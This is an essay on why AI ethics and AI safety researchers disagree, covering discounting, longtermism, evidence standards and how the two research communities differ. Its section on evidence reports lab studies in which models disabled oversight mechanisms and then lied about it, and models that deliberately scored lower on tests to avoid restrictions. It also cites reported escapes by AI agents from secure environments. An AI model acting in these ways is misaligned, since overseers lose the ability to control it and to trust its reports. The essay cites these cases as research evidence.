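|---|---|---|---|
| Social discount rate | 2.0% (2.27%) | 0 to 10% | 2.4% (2.27%) |
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% (1.1%) | 0 to 8% | 0% (0.9%) |
| Declining value of money, η | 1.0 (1.35) | 0 to 5 | 1.3 (1.4) |
| Weight on justice rather than market returns | 70% (61.5%) | 0 to 100% | 80% (78.5%) |

The economists' recommendations had a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points, and about two-thirds fell between 1% and 3%. Drupp and colleagues also asked for the lowest and highest rates each person would be comfortable recommending. A 2% rate was acceptable to 77% of economists and to all but one of the philosophers who answered. Among economists, 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

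Philosophers were more likely than economists to reject pure time preference. Of those who gave a figure, 64% put δ at exactly zero, compared with 25% of economists. One philosopher wrote that time has no moral significance in itself, while another thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people "nearer and dearer to us". Philosophers still recommended much the same overall rate as economists, and half of them recommended a rate equal to their own forecast of the interest rate. The article that followed from the working paper is titled *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023).

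Economists' reasons varied too. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own values for δ, η and g into the Ramsey rule, the median result was 3%, one percentage point above the median recommendation. Only 36 economists recommended exactly the rate that their answers implied. Some said they chose a lower rate because growth is uncertain and a cautious society saves in case its descendants are poor. Others pointed out that unspoilt nature will become scarcer and so more valuable. A low discount rate therefore does not prove that someone cares more about future people, since they may just expect slower growth.

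### How far discounting could go

A harm keeps 1 ÷ (1 + rate)^years of its weight. At 3% a year, that is 74% for a harm 10 years away, 41% for one 30 years away and 5% for one 100 years away. Other rates give very different results:

| Yearly rate | 10 years | 19 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (economists' median δ) | 95% | 91% | 86% | 61% |
| 2% (their median social rate) | 82% | 69% | 55% | 14% |
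| 3% | 74% | 57% | 41% | 5% |
| 10% (the highest anyone recommended) | 39% | 16% | 6% | 0.007% |
| 31% | 7% | 0.6% | 0.03% | almost nothing |

The last row is there because of a gap in forecasts. In a structured debate about AI, the worried camp's median estimate for an existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptical camp's was 0.12%, a ratio of about 167. If the catastrophe came in 2045, 19 years from now, discounting alone would need a rate of about 31% a year to shrink the harm by that factor. A hyperbolic discounter would need a *k* of about 8.7, which would leave a harm just one year away with a tenth of its weight.

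This calculation compares only the size of the two effects. A discount rate should not affect the forecasts themselves, because they are probabilities. Someone who did not care at all about 2045 could still think a catastrophe that year likely. The calculation shows that a discount rate would have to be absurdly high to matter as much as the experts' disagreement about probability.

Discounting influences the dispute even less, because it can divide two people only to the extent that their rates differ. Experts using 0% and 10%, the two extremes among economists, would give a harm in 2045 weights that differ by a factor of 6. At 1% and 3%, the factor would be about 1.5. Over a century, rates of 1% and 3% would produce a factor of 7, so discounting could matter more between people who both expect advanced AI late. But no one in either survey answered as an AI researcher, and AI researchers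 may disagree more than economists do.

### People who do not exist yet

Over thousands of years, even a tiny discount rate leaves future people with almost no weight. At 0.1% a year, people living 10,000 years from now would count about 1/22,000 as much as we do. Anyone who thinks those people matter must reject pure time preference or keep it extremely low. Some of the economists and philosophers who answered the surveys also worried that a rate of zero might require the present generation to live in a "hair shirt" for the sake of its descendants.

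Longtermists accept much of that concern for the far future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, summarise the best-known argument in three claims: the number of people who could live in the future is enormous, their lives will probably be good, and, other things being equal, a future with more good lives is better. It follows that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent those later lives.

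Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that humanity's potential is at least 10^16 future lives, more than a million times the present population. If each of those lives counts as much as ours, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives on average, more than everyone now on Earth. Counting future lives therefore multiplies the size of a catastrophe by a million in the formula for comparing harms. Discounting over the next few decades at any plausible rate changes the result far less.

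Someone can reject the argument and still care about future people. Climate change will hurt people who are going to be born anyway, and someone can give their suffering full weight while denying that it would be a loss if they had never been born. On that view, extinction is terrible for those who die in it but wrongs no later generation, because none would exist. The dispute is therefore mostly about the third claim, that extra good lives make the world better, and has little to do with discounting the future.

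Critics and supporters also use *longtermism* for views of different strength. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, defines it in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) as the idea that far-future effects "should dominate decision-making relative to present concerns", so that reducing the chance of extinction comes before building a hospital. Shulman and Thornley use "longtermists" for anyone particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. A longtermist in their sense could easily still favor building the hospital.

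But Shulman and Thornley agree that the strong version would burden people alive today. They imagine a government that acts on it by paying researchers to avoid slightly risky technologies and building sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. They think voters would throw out any government that tried it. They present their argument as advice to longtermists, and in it they concede much of what critics fear.

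### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Psychologists have used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to test how many people share the longtermist view of extinction. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Almost anybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the gap is larger between the first two outcomes or between the last two. The first gap is larger if immediate deaths matter most, but the second is larger if losing humanity's whole future matters most, and in that case extinction is uniquely bad.

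Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put this question to several groups. They changed the middle outcome to 80% of people dying so that recovery would seem plausible. Some participants saw only the outcomes. Others also read that, if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who thought the second gap was larger, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

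| Group | Bare outcomes | With a very good future |
|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | 95% |

The large difference between the public and the last group is the closest this research comes to measuring one AI camp's values. The group had only 71 people, all of whom named existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues found them through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and through social media groups about existential risk. They did not select for people who work on AI, and they surveyed no comparable group devoted to fighting discrimination. The surveys on discounting covered economists and philosophers, so none of these studies directly measured the values of AI researchers in either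 community.

Some of the original gap between these groups may come from different beliefs about how good the future will be, rather than from different values. As the right-hand column shows, 77% of British members of the public who read that the future would be wonderful found extinction uniquely bad, not far below the 86% of committed people who had not read this. When Schubert and colleagues only reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, the figure rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. Many people had apparently not thought about the long term until they were reminded.

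Schubert and colleagues also asked about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. Among British participants, 47% thought the second gap was larger, twice as many as for the version with deaths. In the United States the increase was smaller, to 29%, and could have been due to chance. The researchers take these answers as a sign that people usually focus on the victims, and pay more attention to the future when nobody dies.

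A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether committed members' values led them to join the community or developed after they joined. They may have already thought extinction uniquely bad, or they may have come to think so after years of reading Parfit and Bostrom with colleagues who agreed.

A later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), surveyed people in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% in each sample thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and 6% to 9% thought it would be good. Asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked it against seven other issues, its average rank was below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above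 only transport and car crashes.

People saw extinction as a real possibility. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before extinction became the top priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. To make the far greater stakes of extinction stand out, they first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than before. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply a harm's probability by its size. Their priorities again stayed the same, although their median estimate of the risk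 fell from 12% to 5%.

So people may not set their priorities by anything like the multiplication in the earlier formula. If experts are similar, a debate could change their probability estimates without changing which problems they work on. Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt a stronger duty to relieve suffering now than to safeguard the future, but they did not examine this closely.

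### Present injustice

Researchers who put existing harms first often appeal to a duty of this kind. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and argue that the ideals behind advanced AI are themselves part of the injustice. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they believe inspired the race to build machines with general intelligence. In the abstract of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace the values behind that race to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and say that its racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread in the movement to build such machines. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid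 accountability.

Torres applied the argument to the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. As HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) reports, Torres thought that powerful people had signed because extinction would affect them too, whereas lesser harms to marginalised people attract no similar list of signatories. By this argument, marginalised people lose either way, because they die with everyone else if advanced AI causes extinction and continue to be ignored if society spends its resources on preventing hypothetical disasters.

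Torres criticised Bostrom for arguing that a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh the certain deaths of many living people, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for preferring one person's torture to dust specks in an astronomical number of eyes. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, argues that analytic philosophy is full of such repugnant thought experiments, so Torres may really be objecting to the whole discipline. That is a fair response about the dust specks, but it is less convincing about Bostrom's argument, which Shulman and Thornley also think would have extreme consequences if a government acted on it.

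The history of eugenics cannot settle the matter either, because an idea's origins do not make it false. Someone could accept the whole account and still want to know whether AI might kill everyone. But Gebru and Torres also claim that people with these attitudes are now building systems that harm particular groups. Evidence about those systems and their makers could support or refute that claim.

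Concern for the worst off does not by itself favour putting present harms first, unless it comes with doubt that a catastrophe will happen. In the earlier table, Expert C gave harms to disadvantaged people six times the usual weight and so ranked biased decisions above a catastrophe, by 6 to 5. But extinction would kill disadvantaged people too. If a quarter of humanity belongs to groups that count six times as much, the average weight of a victim is 2.25, and C's figure for the catastrophe rises from 5 to 11.25. C would then have to rank the catastrophe first.

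The parameter η in the Ramsey rule gives a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person, so it also gives less weight to a dollar for future people if they will be richer. With growth of 2% a year, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as we do. At an η of 2, an extra dollar for them would count about a fiftieth as much as one for us. An egalitarian who expects growth therefore has a reason to favour poor people today over richer people in the future, at least where the harm is a loss of money rather than life.

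The argument from justice is better understood by separating being wronged from being badly off. When a company takes artists' work without paying, or a biased system denies someone a job, the victims have a claim against whoever did it. A court would not postpone a worker's claim for unpaid wages because the money could save more lives elsewhere. One of the philosophers in the survey by Nesje and colleagues drew a similar distinction, setting η at 1.5 in general but at 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, which would make a wrong weigh the same however rich its victims became.

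This also explains the complaint that justice is always deferred. If a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth more than 10 billion lives, almost any present injustice can wait. There will still be a future to protect next year, so the injustice would never be addressed. Longtermists who reject the strong version can avoid this result by treating some duties to living people as fixed, regardless of the calculation.

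Future AI projects could also wrong people. A company that knowingly risked everyone's life to build a more powerful system would wrong everyone, including billions of poor people who had no say in it. Someone who cares about accountability has as much reason to object to this as to a biased hiring system. Torres would presumably answer that biased hiring is already happening while the other case is hypothetical, but that is an argument about evidence.

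### The case from present lives

Longtermism may not be necessary to justify preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on it even if future generations do not matter at all. They use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis by which officials judge road safety and pollution rules:

1. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make a chance of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
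2. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of under 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. They propose a decade of spending on measures such as vaccines, early detection of new diseases, arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They assume that it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
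4. Such a reduction would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. They suppose that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7%, the highest official rate. It is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The benefits therefore exceed the costs even without counting foreigners or people not yet born. Discounting removes about half the value but does not change this result. At a discount rate of 31% a year, however, the benefit would be only about $85 billion and the programme would fail the test.

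The weakest step is the assumed reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that, across a large number of possible worlds consistent with what we know, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand, or 0.1 percentage points. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, but there has never been a catastrophe of this size to check either figure against.

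The result also covers three dangers. In the costing, around $300 billion would go towards preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion towards AI. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy could therefore accept the total because of the pandemics alone.

The argument only partly answers Gebru and Torres. It shows that someone can fear an AI catastrophe without caring more about imaginary people than real ones. But it gives every American life the same value and does not address who is responsible for a harm. It also shows only that the spending is worth more than it costs. The same might be true of a programme of audits against biased decisions, and Shulman and Thornley do not compare the two.

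Their figures do show that the AI part depends little on unusual values. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to living Americans, then spending $10 billion on AI safety pays for itself if it cuts the risk by about 0.002 points. Suppose that experts A and B from the earlier table put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 1% and 0.01%. A would approve the spending if it could remove one 500th of the risk, while B would want it to remove about a fifth. They could therefore disagree about the spending even if they agreed about the value of every life involved.

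## Observed harm and theoretical argument as grounds for concern

Two experts may read the same papers and still disagree about the probability of a catastrophe because they accept different kinds of evidence. An auditor can show that a hiring system is biased by comparing its decisions about real applicants, but human extinction has never happened, so concern about it has to rest on theory, laboratory experiments and comparisons with other events. Some experts think this is too little evidence to justify costly policies, while others think that waiting for more could be fatal.

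### Why documented harms might come first

People can count the victims of a documented harm and trace its causes. They can also check whether a policy reduced it, for example by testing whether hiring decisions became fairer after a government made companies fix biased systems. If a government instead spends money on preventing an AI takeover and no takeover happens, it is hard to tell whether the policy worked or the danger never existed.

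Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on forecasts of extinction, though they don't object to academics or companies making them. They reason that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from publishing AI models for anyone to download would disadvantage everyone who benefits from them, and would owe those people an explanation. Citing an expert's estimate of 10% would not explain the decision unless the expert could say where the number came from.

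Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. Human extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

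A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on future technology and on how companies and governments behave, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

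That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more, and they argue that track records cannot show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

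Exaggeration is easier to detect than this example suggests. The forecasters differ only on events with a probability below 1%, which make up just one in a hundred of the events in the example. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. The forecaster would expect about three to happen, but almost certainly none would. However, skill at forecasting dam failures or freak storms might not carry over to AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

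Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. They admit that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but set those reasons aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to prove the case. Their argument therefore depends partly on who carries the burden of proof, which is not a statistical question.

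One reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether the policies should also do some good if it were high.

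### The case against waiting for proof

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. If so, someone who insists on an observed case before acting will do nothing while action is still possible, whether or not the danger is real.

Recoverable harms differ from extinction because people are left to learn from the first case. A man who goes to prison because a face recognition system misidentified him cannot get the time back, but lawyers can expose the error and police can change their methods before it happens to someone else.

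A good safety record can also mislead. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times successfully before it exploded in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings, though they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of exploding on each launch would still have a 39% chance of surviving the first nine.

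AI's record is also hard to extrapolate from because the technology keeps changing. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that if someone managed to plot a trend in deaths caused by AI, it would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But the trend would describe present systems, and people who fear extinction are worried about future ones.

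Theory can also help people decide what to look for. Early researchers on the ozone hole and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it, which led others to check for it. If everyone had waited until the damage was obvious, they would have had less time to respond.

People who want precautions against AI need some positive reason to take the danger seriously, beyond the possibility that the harm would be irreversible. An alien invasion might also be irreversible, but as Narayanan and Kapoor say, governments don't worry much about that.

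Experts who worry about long-term harms have some observed evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In one laboratory study, researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

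Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ended in December 2025, judged that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control because they failed at long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to other computers. By August 2026, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) had reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Such incidents are observations rather than theory. They make some steps towards a catastrophe more believable, but they do not show that the last steps would follow.

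### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The same disagreement has shaped arguments about regulation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce future risks from advanced AI, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, published an essay calling for evidence-based AI policy. They argued that policies that commit a government heavily should require strong evidence of the risk. They also asked for research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

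Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence available to governments is not a fair sample of the harms. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model will often still associate the group with unflattering ideas. Because a handful of countries produce most AI research, researchers have paid more attention to Western concerns about race and gender than to caste in India.

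Most of these examples are present harms, so the dispute is not simply between evidence from AI ethics and theory from AI safety. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford University, dismissed proposals to regulate AI discrimination, saying there had not been "massive evidence" of it. A government that demands very strong proof before regulating may ignore both communities.

Casper and colleagues also warn that industries use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They found that five of the essay's 17 authors had commercial affiliations it did not disclose, including one who was vice president of AI research at Meta. The undisclosed affiliations are a reason to read the essay carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because doctors had already seen many smokers die.

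Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two types of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with an AI system, while *process* regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is also a good reason to require the label quickly, because the label produces information.

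Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems with the government, allow outsiders to assess the risks, and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. The measures aren't tied to a particular danger, so they could reveal a biased system as well as an uncontrollable one. Casper and colleagues answer possible complaints about paperwork by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They also respond to the objection that the information might lead to stricter laws, saying this would happen only if it persuaded policymakers.

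The two sides have since moved closer. By mid-2025 Bommasani and the same co-authors, joined by three others, were recommending tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and legal protection for independent researchers who look for faults in AI models. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty, and suggested that governments decide in advance how to respond if particular evidence appears. People could agree on such a plan even if they disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear.

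But these measures would not satisfy everyone. The pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 is a substantive restriction, the type of rule that Casper and colleagues think ignorance might justify postponing. Someone who expects an irreversible catastrophe within a few years may doubt there is time to collect the reports first.

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes faster than evidence about its effects accumulates. Governments that act too early may adopt rules that do not work and are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

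The dilemma also influenced which risks Bengio and colleagues covered. They concentrated on those from the most advanced AI because scientists understand them least. As a result, the 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues hope that other bodies, such as a new United Nations scientific panel, will deal with these. A researcher on bias might understandably be frustrated that the topic got less attention because the evidence on it was better.

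Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The edition does not necessarily represent the views of any of them. But if they broadly accept its description of the evidence, much of their disagreement must be about how much evidence is enough.

### Long arguments and small doubts

The theoretical case for catastrophe usually has several steps. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a 2021 essay by Alex Flint reduces it to four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, uncoordinated companies competing for profit make things worse, and prudence calls for precaution. The last premise is a judgement about how to act, so evidence about AI could not establish it.

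A more detailed version might have five steps:

1. Someone builds AI that is capable of overpowering humanity.
2. The AI has goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Its developers fail to notice or correct this.
4. They give it enough access to money, computers or machinery to act on those goals.
5. People cannot regain control before the damage becomes permanent.

If an expert gives each of the five steps a probability of 72.5%, the probability of all five is 0.725^5, or 20%. An expert who gives each step 26% gets 0.26^5, or 0.12%. These totals match the median forecasts of the worried and sceptical camps in the structured debate mentioned earlier, although the forecasters did not necessarily reach them this way. The two experts' probabilities differ by a factor of less than three on each step, but about 167 on the conclusion.

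A moderate distrust of theory can therefore lead two experts to disagree enormously, even if they differ little on any single fact. Forecasters with good records have cited their distrust of long theoretical arguments as one reason for their low estimates. They have a point, because each step in an argument can sound convincing while the whole remains unlikely.

But multiplying the steps can also give the wrong answer, partly because the result depends on how finely someone divides the argument. If an expert splits each of the five steps in two and, out of habit, still gives all ten a probability of 72.5%, the total falls from 20% to 4% even though the danger has not changed. The smaller steps should have received higher probabilities, but people do not always adjust them enough.

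Another problem is that the steps may depend on one another. The multiplication is correct only if the probability of each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is by nature very hard to control, in which case every step has a 90% chance of happening. If it is not, every step has a 10% chance. Looked at separately, each step has a probability of 26%:

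**(0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.26**

The chance of all five happening is nevertheless about 12%:

**(0.2 × 0.9^5) + (0.8 × 0.1^5) = 0.118**

This is a hundred times the figure you get by multiplying five 26% chances together. Dependence between the steps can also make a catastrophe less likely than simple multiplication suggests. If an AI system did something alarming early on, developers might become more careful and governments might intervene, which would make the later steps less likely.

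Bengio and colleagues describe several ways an AI system might come to act against people's wishes. Someone could deliberately instruct it to. Its developers could reward the wrong thing, as in an experiment where human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at getting them right. Or the system could draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers once trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

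If each of the five steps could happen in two independent ways, each with a probability of 26%, the chance of each step happening would be 1 − 0.74^2, or 45%. The chance of all five happening would then be 1.9%, about 16 times the original 0.12%.

One can also reverse the calculation and treat safety as the outcome that needs many things to go right. If ten companies build dangerous systems and each has an independent 98% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, the chance that all ten avoid one is only 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe, close to the worried camp's estimate. Listing the steps helps show where two people disagree, but the total depends a good deal on who writes the list.

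### How sure is sure enough?

No amount of evidence makes a scientific claim completely certain, so scientists have to decide when they have enough to accept it. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but we can accept with less evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the buckles would do little harm.

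Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*. Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Like AI researchers now, they faced a theoretical catastrophe with no precedent, but they could use physics to assess the risk.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) applied the idea to studies of whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers who set a stricter standard of statistical significance will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. They can reduce both kinds of error only with a better experiment, for example one with more animals. Otherwise, their choice of standard depends on whether they would rather risk regulating a harmless chemical or leaving people exposed to a harmful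 one. Modellers and clinical researchers faced a similar choice early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

In simple cases, we can calculate how sure someone needs to be. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real. If the probability of the danger is p, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when:

**p > C ÷ L**

The table applies this rule to the two camps' median forecasts.

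| Size of the loss | Probability needed | Worried camp (20%) | Sceptical camp (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the cost | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 100 times the cost | 1% | Act | Do not act |
| 4 times the cost | 25% | Do not act | Do not act |

The camps would disagree about any precaution when the loss it is meant to prevent is between 5 and about 830 times its cost. Outside that range, they could agree on what to do without agreeing on how likely the loss is.

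The right-hand side of the formula depends on values. A sceptic might put the risk at 0.12% and, counting only people alive today, think the loss would be 100 times the cost of the precaution. They would need a probability of 1% to support the precaution, so they oppose it. If they then decide that future generations matter too, and that the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the threshold falls to 0.1% and their estimate of 0.12% is enough. Only their values have changed, although to an observer they seem to have started accepting weaker evidence.

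Values can also affect how expensive a precaution seems. If the money for it would otherwise help people harmed by biased systems, someone who gives those people extra weight will consider the precaution more expensive and demand a higher probability of harm before supporting it. Evidence standards and values therefore partly overlap as explanations for the split. An expert who says there is not enough evidence to act could mean that the probability is low, the loss is not so terrible, or the precaution costs too much.

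Richard Jeffrey argued that a scientist's job is to assign a probability to a claim, not to accept or reject it, so that others can decide what to do. Isaac Levi objected that the argument from inductive risk conflates deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability must still accept that the probability is correct, and that claim could also be wrong. Douglas adds that scientists also risk error when they choose methods and interpret data, and that policymakers never see most of those choices. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, considers Jeffrey's and Levi's objections still unanswered.

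Jeffrey's advice would partly help with AI. An expert could report a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and leave politicians to decide whether that is too high. Readers could then see that the expert opposed a costly policy partly because of the low figure. But when nobody has good data, the figure depends on choices, such as which past events to use for comparison and how seriously to take a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory. Researchers who most fear missing a real danger may choose differently from those who most fear a false alarm.

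Even when experts report their uncertainty fully and honestly, someone must still choose which estimate to act on. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is about 0.5%. A government that tolerates risks of up to 1% would accept this one based on the average but not the upper figure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows developers to use either the average or the upper end of the range when they estimate how much an AI system adds to a danger. Using the upper end is more cautious, but data cannot settle how cautious to be. Partly because the estimates are so unreliable, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that they inform decisions about AI without determining them.

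People who do not fear extinction can also favor this kind of caution. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also suggests that regulators could forbid some uses of AI in fields like healthcare and lending when the risks are very uncertain, even if nobody has shown those risks to be critical. An AI ethics researcher who wants a bank to prove that its lending system is fair before using it makes the same demand as a safety researcher who wants a company to prove that it can control a powerful model. Both would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would put it on whoever wants the restriction.

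## Separate research communities and competition for attention

The last of the four explanations is social. People choose a field partly because of what already worries them. They then learn its methods, work with its members, and compete with other fields for money and attention. Any of this could drive researchers apart even if they started out with similar views. There is good evidence that the two communities mostly work separately, some evidence on whether warnings of extinction distract the public from present harms, and very little on whether joining a community changes what a person believes.

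### How a field could shape its members

AI ethics and AI safety have different origins. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI ethics to applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. They trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and say effective altruism has heavily influenced it since. Someone angry about discrimination and someone afraid of extinction would therefore probably enter different fields and find colleagues who already shared their concern.

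Training in separate communities would then expose ethics and safety researchers to different evidence. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compared 3,550 papers, found that ethics researchers often involve the people an AI system affects in their studies, while safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers check the written reasoning of AI models for signs of bad behaviour, a method ethics researchers had not taken up. A person who spends years talking to rejected job applicants will learn a lot about present harm, while a person who spends years catching models in deception will find it easier to imagine one deceiving its makers about something important. Both can be rational and still disagree about what is likely.

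Newcomers may also pick up the hostility. Häggström recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing until shortly before a 2022 talk on AI safety. By then he had begun a year at OpenAI and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this is exaggerated but partly true.

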